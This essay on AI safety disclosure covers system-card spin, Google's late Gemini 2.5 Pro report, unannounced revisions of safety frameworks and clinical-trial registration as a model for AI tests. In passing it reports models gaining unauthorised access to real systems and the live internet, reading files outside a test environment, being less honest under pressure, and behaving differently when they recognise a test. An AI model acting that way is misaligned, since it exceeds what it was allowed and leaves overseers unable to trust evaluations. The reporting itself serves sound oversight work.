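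Before publication, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview check a near-final draft of the alignment chapter against the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview judged the draft fair and wrote that it included UK AISI's most critical conclusions. Anthropic thought this verdict slightly too favorable, given the concerns Mythos Preview had listed alongside it. The check does not address CAISS's complaint about the headline, because Mythos Preview was asked only about the chapter. It did reveal to outsiders, who could not otherwise have known, that Anthropic had expected some of the regressions as a trade-off for improving the model in other ways. The chapter does not explain those decisions.

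### CAISS on the other companies

CAISS also found regressions comparable to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar limits on transparency in the cards it read from OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which happens when test questions leak into the training data. But it said Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give.

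Any honest system card is likely to report some regressions. If a developer compares two equally safe models on 100 independent measures, two or three will show a statistically significant decline by chance. A card with no regressions would be more suspicious than one with several. CAISS found regressions at more than one company, which is weak evidence that models are getting less safe and stronger evidence that readers need to look beyond the headline.

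CAISS also complains that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's best benchmark results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's safeguards made it awkward to test by refusing some of the evaluators' questions or passing them to Opus 4.8.

### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a result look better than the data warrant. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) examined 72 published trials in which the treatment had not clearly beaten its comparison on the main measure. It found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) and 36 full articles (50%). A typical method was to stress a favourable secondary result. The paper's definition covers spin whatever the motive.

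Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) then tested whether spin affects readers, in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either a published abstract with spin or a version rewritten without it. Those who read the spun abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. Spin influenced even trained readers, though probably not by much, and it may have made them slightly suspicious.

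Anthropic's summary of its prompt-injection tests fits the definition quite well. It emphasizes a record on a benchmark with little room left for improvement and omits the worst result. The sabotage result is harder to judge. Researchers name a trial's main measure in advance, so a critic can say exactly what the abstract should have reported, but a system card has hundreds of results and no main one. A two-page summary of this 319-page card has to leave out nearly everything, and two honest people would choose different results to include.

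The 58% applies only to trials with a disappointing main result, so it can't be used to estimate how many system cards have spin. The effect on readers could be larger for a card than for an abstract, because a clinician with doubts can quickly read a ten-page article, whereas the browsing figures are on page 97 of a document that even specialists skim. The effect could also be smaller, if readers already discount what a company writes about its own product. The cancer trial doesn't show which is true. It would still help if the summary gave, for each subject, the worst significant change from the model being replaced. For Mythos 5, that would have taken two or three more sentences.

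### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published a corrected card on 11 June, with a list of the changes. The original card put the wrong model's name on figures in three sections, gave the wrong setting for a business simulation and misdescribed a chart about the model's welfare. The biggest change concerned a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop rival models. CAISS had objected to a measure that reduced the model's performance without explicit notice to users. According to the corrected card, the safeguard sends such requests to an Opus model, and Anthropic's apps notify the user. None of the listed corrections affects the regressions.

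The system card still contains one inconsistency. In the executive summary, Anthropic says that alignment risk, the danger of serious harm from the model's own misbehaviour, "remains" low. In the section that contains the assessment, it calls the risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The summary's wording, like the wrong label on OpenAI's deception chart, made the company's position look worse than it was.

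Two months later, in August, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", the word the summary had used. It cited incidents during hacking tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of AISI's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their hacking safeguards in all of these cases. A misconfigured test environment had let them onto the internet in the incidents disclosed in July, whereas UK AISI had given Mythos 5 access on purpose.

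In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it raised the rating because it had become less certain, not because a model had done worse in the alignment tests. It adds that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this much uncertainty justifies "low". But he doubts that the company's monitoring would notice serious misbehaviour, which is part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had found the July incidents only by searching roughly 141,000 old transcripts, and even that search missed some of the relevant ones. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic describes a fourth case, which it discovered in August. The case dated from January, five months before the company called the risk "very low".

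Anthropic's next executive summary, in the Fable 5.1 card, was franker. It describes the results on harmful requests as "mixed", reports a "slight regression" in misaligned behaviour compared with Claude Opus 5, and says that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent models. It also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment, an embarrassing result of the kind missing from the June summary.

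Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 reported that recognising a test affected the model's behaviour in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong contributor cheema argues that the wording of these results is confusing, their disclosure is incomplete and, more importantly, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changes. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and readers of the card cannot work out by how much.

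## Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report and safety promises changed without notice

Google published no system card when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, whereas Anthropic had one out for Mythos 5 on launch day, so critics could look up that model's unfavourable results. In Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind wrote that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" and gave scores for reasoning, mathematics and coding. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that the announcement did not mention safety.

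Google called the release "experimental". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that Google uses experimental releases to try out a model in a limited way and collect feedback. She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product. But this release was hardly limited. Google first offered the model to developers and paying subscribers, and four days later opened it to all users of the free Gemini app, 9to5Google reported. TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

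| Date in 2025 | What Google released | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, for subscribers and developers | – |
| 29 March | The model, for all free users | 4 days |
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety | 22 days |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with results of specific safety tests | 34 days |
| Late June | A longer report | 3 months |
| Late August | The names of some outside testers | 5 months |

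Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". He offered two possible explanations, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until a model was available to all users. Doshi's account fits the second explanation. However, Google later told TIME that it gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to launch.

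In the April update, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. If that was right, the delay did not hide a model that Google considered dangerous, but users could not know this for 34 days.

### Promises without a deadline

Critics accused Google of breaking three earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" that were more powerful than the current industry frontier. Google's own benchmark claims put Gemini 2.5 Pro in that category. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes all three.

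None of the quoted passages sets a deadline, so it is very hard to prove that Google broke its promises. Google could call the accusation "inaccurate" in April and say in August that it was fulfilling its commitments. Still, the critics have the better argument about the purpose of the promises, because a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model.

The accusation about outside testing is stronger. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments took part in assessing risks. Its April update mentioned outside testers without naming them, and Google did not answer Fortune's questions about the British and American government institutes. It confirmed the British institute's role only in August, when 60 UK lawmakers accused it of "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach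 of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested. If Google had already agreed to those terms, it could not have justified the delay by calling the model "experimental".

### Other late reports, and practice since then

OpenAI had been just as slow the month before with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool in February 2025 and published the system card 22 days later, though it gave Transformer some information about the safety tests on request. In April it released GPT-4.1 and said it would publish no safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Yet it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so readers could not tell whether it was still below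 the risk thresholds that GPT-4o had stayed under. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by the end of August.

The three largest developers have since published cards for their main models much more promptly. OpenAI published cards with GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Willison, a programmer who blogs about new models, linked to Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day the model was released in November 2025. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page card in April 2026 even for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public.

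These examples don't give an average delay, and neither does Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards that shows when each was last updated rather than first published. In April 2025 Google had promised a fuller report only "once per model family", and one of Bankston's worries was that it would stop publishing separate results for specialised versions. But by November 2026 the list included separate cards for many of them, such as versions for audio and for controlling a computer.

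### Why silence should not pay

Economic theory predicts that companies will publish even bad results when no law requires it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), buyers assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavourable to the product. A seller whose product is better than buyers assume can then gain by disclosing the information.

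Suppose five developers have tested their models for the same danger and found failure rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Readers know these five rates but not which developer has which. They assume that any developer that hasn't disclosed its rate has the average of the undisclosed rates.

| Round | Rates still unpublished | Readers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | The developers with 2% and 4% |
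| 2 | 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | The developer with 6% |
| 3 | 8%, 10% | 9% | The developer with 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | Nobody |

Only the worst developer stays silent, and readers correctly infer its rate. Economists call this process unravelling.

The process works only if developers can't lie about their results and lose almost nothing by publishing them. If writing a report or revealing test methods to rivals hurts a developer as much as looking 1.5 percentage points worse, the process stops after the second round. The developer with 8% would gain only one point by publishing, so neither it nor the developer with 10% publishes.

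Readers also need to know whether the developer has a result to publish. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a developer that withheld bad results from one that never ran the test. A similar problem arises with an EU requirement to summarise training data, though this doesn't concern safety results. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for one GPT-5.6 model, Luna, but none for another, Sol. OpenAI may not have needed to publish a second summary if it built Sol from Luna, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

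Doshi had ruled out this excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that Google had already run its safety tests. A reader who applied the theory strictly would then have assumed the worst. Judging by Google's later results, that would have been too pessimistic. Haste or the effort of writing the report is a more likely explanation for the delay than an alarming result.

### Why silence often pays anyway

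Readers must also be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether they are in a laboratory game, where a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions.

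In the example with five developers, suppose readers always assume that a silent developer has the overall average failure rate of 6%. The developers with rates of 2% and 4% publish, and those with 8% and 10% have no reason to. Readers then believe that two models with an average failure rate of 9% fail only 6% of the time.

Developers usually publish some results and leave out others, as Google did when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro with benchmark scores and no safety results. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one attribute, but receivers did not become more suspicious. If customers behave the same way, a developer can publish excellent coding scores without making them wonder about the missing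 safety results.

Neither experiment involved AI companies or their readers. Journalists and policy specialists noticed Google's missing card within days, so at least some readers are as sceptical as the theory requires. Most of the app's users probably never looked for a card. They also seldom get the feedback that made receivers more sceptical in the laboratory, because unpublished results usually stay unknown. A VoxEU article on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

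Public rankings can help by giving companies no credit for what they leave out. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. The institute mentions that Google released documents for Gemini 2.5 late and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The index covers much more than safety, so a company can publish its system cards on time and still score badly.

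The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines companies' safety conduct and disclosure in its grades. In July 2026 its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies. None of the three failing companies answered the survey, so their grades may partly reflect their failure to respond rather than worse safety. The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns.

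Rankings can use only what the people who compile them can see. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

### Promises that change between versions

Companies can also drop a promise without saying so. In the first *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (April 2025), Google wrote that it would publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". Google published such results on 28 April. In the opening paragraph of the 9 May version, Google removed the promise of regular reports and wrote instead that it might update model cards "from time-to-time".

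The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies tell readers about such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and the companies' changelogs and announcements describing the revisions. The study compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and covers 710 commitments, including new ones.

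For each pair of versions, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment from the earlier version. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

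When Meta weakened its response to high-risk models, it stated in its changelog that "Do not release" had become "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft was only partly open about its change. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, changed this to every twelve, and described the change as "adjusting the update cadence". OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause, and didn't mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

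Zhu calculates two rates of silent revision:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The company gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. They contained 392 material changes, of which 134 were partly announced and 118 were not announced at all. The lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes, is 30%. The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced ones, is 64%.

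Companies were also less clear about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one:

| Type of change | Number | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |

On the strict count, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x". It deleted the number, which made the threshold less precise, and told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions (Google DeepMind, 2025). The difference between weakenings and strengthenings appears in seven of the eight revisions,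 so it does not come from a single company.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48%. That assumption is probably too generous to the companies, since a new commitment to hold meetings doesn't make up for dropping a commitment to pause. Zhu also counted any change that went in both directions as a weakening, and excluding those changes lowers the 75% to 70%.

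### Anthropic's marked-up copies and xAI's silence

Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five revisions of its framework, showing every change to the text. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes, all marked. The prose accounts Anthropic published with the marked-up copy did not fully identify two of the five.

But Anthropic provided no marked-up copy for its largest revision, in February 2026. Its account of that revision is more than 14,000 words long and explains at length why the company was giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Zhu still found that 58 of the 86 material changes were not fully identified, and 27 were not identified at all. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

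Zhu found no account of xAI's four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. In one change, xAI removed a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a test and substituted a general description of acceptable risk.

The headline rates of silent changes leave out xAI because it gave no account of its changes to check them against. Counting all 88 of its changes as silent would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%. The headline rates also leave out Anthropic's marked-up revisions, and including those would lower the rates.

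### How reliable the coding is

Claude Fable 5.1 did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed hundreds of its decisions. During the later checks, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified silent changes as partly announced. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate was 20%.

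Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and had also written the rules and formed the hypothesis. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu's final decisions on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent at about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. Even so, the models' strict rates for the sample were within six percentage points of Zhu's.

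Anthropic makes all the models that did the coding and is also one of the companies in the study. Its strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a human coder with no stake in the result would be a better check. Zhu has released the documents and every coding decision, so someone else could recode them.

Zhu does not claim that the companies intended to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may summarize a revision's themes and overlook the individual commitments that changed. Current laws require an explanation of changes, but a general one can satisfy them, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A marked-up copy would meet this requirement, but readers would still have to interpret the edits. The one Zhu traced has 15 edits, six of them editorial,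 and does not show which of the others matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment.

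## Antidepressant trials and the registration of research

Zhu could count the silent changes to safety frameworks because the companies had published both versions, but nobody outside a company can count the test results it has never published. Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials, except that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the missing results in its files.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared those files with the medical journals. It covered 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The researchers looked for an article about each trial and, when they found none, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

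| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that 38 of the 74 trials (51%) showed this.

The 11 recast trials had all failed on their primary outcome, the measure researchers name in advance as the main test of a drug. Two articles reported that result less prominently than a favourable one. The other nine left it out, which goes further than spin in an abstract.

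Turner and colleagues expressed the drugs' benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. The effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32% overall and of 11% to 69% for individual drugs. If patients' results follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that the average patient on the drug does better than 62% of those on placebo, and 0.41 raises this to 66%. The drugs did beat placebo on the full evidence, so the journals exaggerated a real benefit.

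The missing trials account for only part of the exaggeration. When Turner and colleagues used the FDA's figures but counted only the trials that had appeared in journals, the effect was 0.37. Leaving out trials therefore raised it from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raised it to 0.41. The split is approximate because these are pooled averages, but it suggests that someone who recovered every missing AI safety test, and accepted the published ones as reported, would still have too favorable a view of the results.

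The comparison was possible because a company seeking FDA approval to sell a drug must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application, and must specify beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. It can't later exclude a trial because the results were disappointing. After the trial, the company reports the results using the specified methods and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials to journals or the journals had rejected them.

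### What registration changed

A trial registry is a public version of the FDA's list. Before the first patient joins a trial, researchers record its purpose and its primary and secondary outcomes in the registry, which dates the entry. Anyone can then see if the trial's results never appear, or if an article presents a different main outcome from the one registered.

Switching outcomes matters because a trial may measure dozens of them. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes. By the usual standard, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. An article that presents the lucky outcome as the main one can mislead readers even if all its numbers are correct.

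The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the editors of 11 leading journals, who form the ICMJE, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had registered it by the time enrollment began. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many drug and device trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date. The CONSORT guidelines, which hundreds of journals endorse, allow researchers to change an outcome after the trial has begun if the article reports the change and gives the reason.

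The most quoted evidence that registration works comes from large heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements, each funded by the US government's heart institute at more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

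This was not an experiment, and Kaplan and Irvin say it can't establish a cause. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. They found no sign that the later trials compared treatments with stronger alternatives, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. The outcomes did become harder to improve, however. By a rough count of their list, 14 of the earlier trials and 21 of the later ones measured events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and the rest used measures such as blood pressure or artery width. But the success rate also fell among the trials that measured events, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

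Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. Researchers registered these trials before publishing the results, but had probably already started many of them.

A better clue is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present those measures as primary, about half of the trials could have looked successful, close to the rate before 2000. This shows how much switching measures could have raised the success rate, but not how often the earlier researchers did it.

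*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with journal articles for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had published all 15 successful trials and had reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful ones (47%) as unsuccessful, compared with 11% for the older drugs in Turner's earlier study. The journals exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

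The paper's list of trials also gives registry numbers, which allow a comparison that the researchers did not make themselves:

| Unsuccessful trials of the four newer drugs | Published as unsuccessful | Recast as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one (7) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every trial with a registry number was published, but registration did not prevent recasting. The two recast trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that pooled them, handled dropouts differently from the original plan and reported a significant benefit. There were few trials, and five of the six unpublished ones tested a single drug, so its maker's publishing habits may explain the publication pattern as much as the registry does. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that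 lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway.

*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* reports similar results for drugs in neurology and psychiatry. Before the 2007 law applied, 10 of 29 unsuccessful trials went unpublished, and afterwards all six were published. Six is a very small sample, and if the old rate had continued, there would still have been an 8% chance that all six were published.

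### Rules that nobody enforced

By 2015 registration was routine, and the leading medical journals had all promised to report trial outcomes properly. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether they did, by comparing the outcomes of every trial published in five of them over six weeks that autumn with the trial's protocol or registry entry. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

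The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none. Some editors defended the practice, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether each switch favoured the treatment, so the 87% is a rate of broken reporting rules and does not directly measure exaggeration. They could find the discrepancies only because the trial researchers had put their plans on record.

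Late reporting is easier to measure. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 1,722 (40.9%) within the year allowed and for 2,686 (63.8%) on time or late. The median time from a trial's primary completion date to submission was 424 days, and compliance had not improved since July 2018. Companies were considerably more likely than universities and other non-government sponsors to report on time, and so were sponsors with many trials, perhaps because they have staff for such work.

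DeVito and colleagues blame a lack of enforcement. The FDA can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, but it rejected a petition to start imposing them, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties shows no fine for any of the eight. In spring 2026, the agency reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report results, after an analysis found none for 29.6% of eligible studies (Citeline's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026)).

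| Rule | Penalty for breaking it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Give the FDA all results before selling a drug | No approval | The FDA had the results of the 23 antidepressant trials that never appeared in journals |
| Register a trial before enrolling patients (journals, 2004) | No publication | The registration rate rose by 73% within five months in 2005 |
| Declare any change of outcome (CONSORT) | None in practice | 58 of 67 trials broke the rule |
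| Post results within a year (law of 2007) | Fines, which the FDA has not used | 41% of trials met the deadline |

Researchers complied best when somebody could withhold something they badly wanted. This evidence is only suggestive, because the four rules also differ in many other ways, and Turner and colleagues note that many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or not at all. But this explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that a public registry is enough. Registration made hidden trials and switched outcomes visible, but somebody still had to look for them and act on what they found.

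### A filing rule for AI tests

The equivalent for AI would be that a developer files a list of its safety tests with an outside body before it runs them, and afterwards reports a result for every test on the list. The invented developer from the first section, with its 500 harmful requests, might file an entry like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The release candidate, with and without the app's safeguards |
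| Test | 500 single-message harmful requests in English |
| Measure | Share of responses that the grader flags, with the grader's error rates |
| Baseline | The model now on sale |
| Threshold | Above 2.5%, no release until the company has added safeguards |
| Status | Main test for harmful requests |

With that entry filed, the company could not have switched the baseline to last year's model after seeing the results. Under the same rule, OpenAI would have had to say which score would put o3 at its High level for biology, and Anthropic would have had to choose its main test of hidden instructions before it knew that Mythos 5 did badly on web browsing. The rule would not have corrected the wrong label on the GPT-5 slide. The entry specifies results with and without safeguards because developers seldom give both. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025)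 found this in a survey of their reports.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes something similar. Before deciding on a release, developers would register the kinds of harm they will test for, the failure rates they want to be able to detect, how they will choose their prompts, and what result would settle the decision. Registering the target rate would expose tests that are too small. By Kaur's calculation, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, so anyone could object to a plan for 500 before the developer had a result to defend.

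Kaur also wants developers to try each procedure on a model they know has the dangerous ability. Suppose a procedure elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it elicits none from the model being tested, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the procedure elicited harm from 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the same result would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Readers can't tell how much a clean result lowers the odds without knowing both rates, and Kaur says developers almost never report these rates.

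An older proposal, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that developers turn each danger threshold into a test score, which it describes as hard. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) includes a registered protocol for thresholds that would allow or block a deployment, but reports no experiments with it.

One research group registered a study of whether chatbots help novices do dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and the others had only the internet. The registered primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with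 models (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Someone who wanted to cause alarm could have led with the same trial's results on growing cells. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after seeing the data, they estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome and labelled the pooled estimate as post hoc, readers can tell which result was the planned test. That test was weak because there were only nine successes in total. Its interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, so a developer could not honestly cite the result as proof that the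 models were harmless.

Hong and colleagues do not work for a developer and were not testing a model before its release. Anthropic has taken a partial step toward registration by printing cutoffs for some of its biology tests in its cards. But the cutoffs appear in the same document as the scores, so unless an earlier card contains the same cutoff, readers have to trust that the company chose it before seeing the scores.

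### Objections

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas developers go on adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a plan filed in March may refer to a version that no longer exists in June. Developers can solve this fairly easily for automated tests by filing the test in advance, running it again on the final version and recording which version produced each score. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test of ability in which researchers fixed the whole specification before collecting any data, and their software stopped if a company's server returned a different version of the model. Tests with human experts take too long to repeat, so the developer can only say that the experts used an earlier version, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1.

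Testers also think of new tests as they go, and some of the most important findings are unplanned. Anthropic searched old transcripts and discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems. A rule that counted only registered tests would discourage that kind of search. Goldacre and colleagues used a workable solution in medicine, treating any openly declared change as correct reporting. They added two outcomes to their own study after writing the protocol, and said so. A developer could likewise mark late additions as exploratory, as OpenAI now does with some tests in its system cards. It would need to list every exploratory test it had run, or it could use the label to hide bad results.

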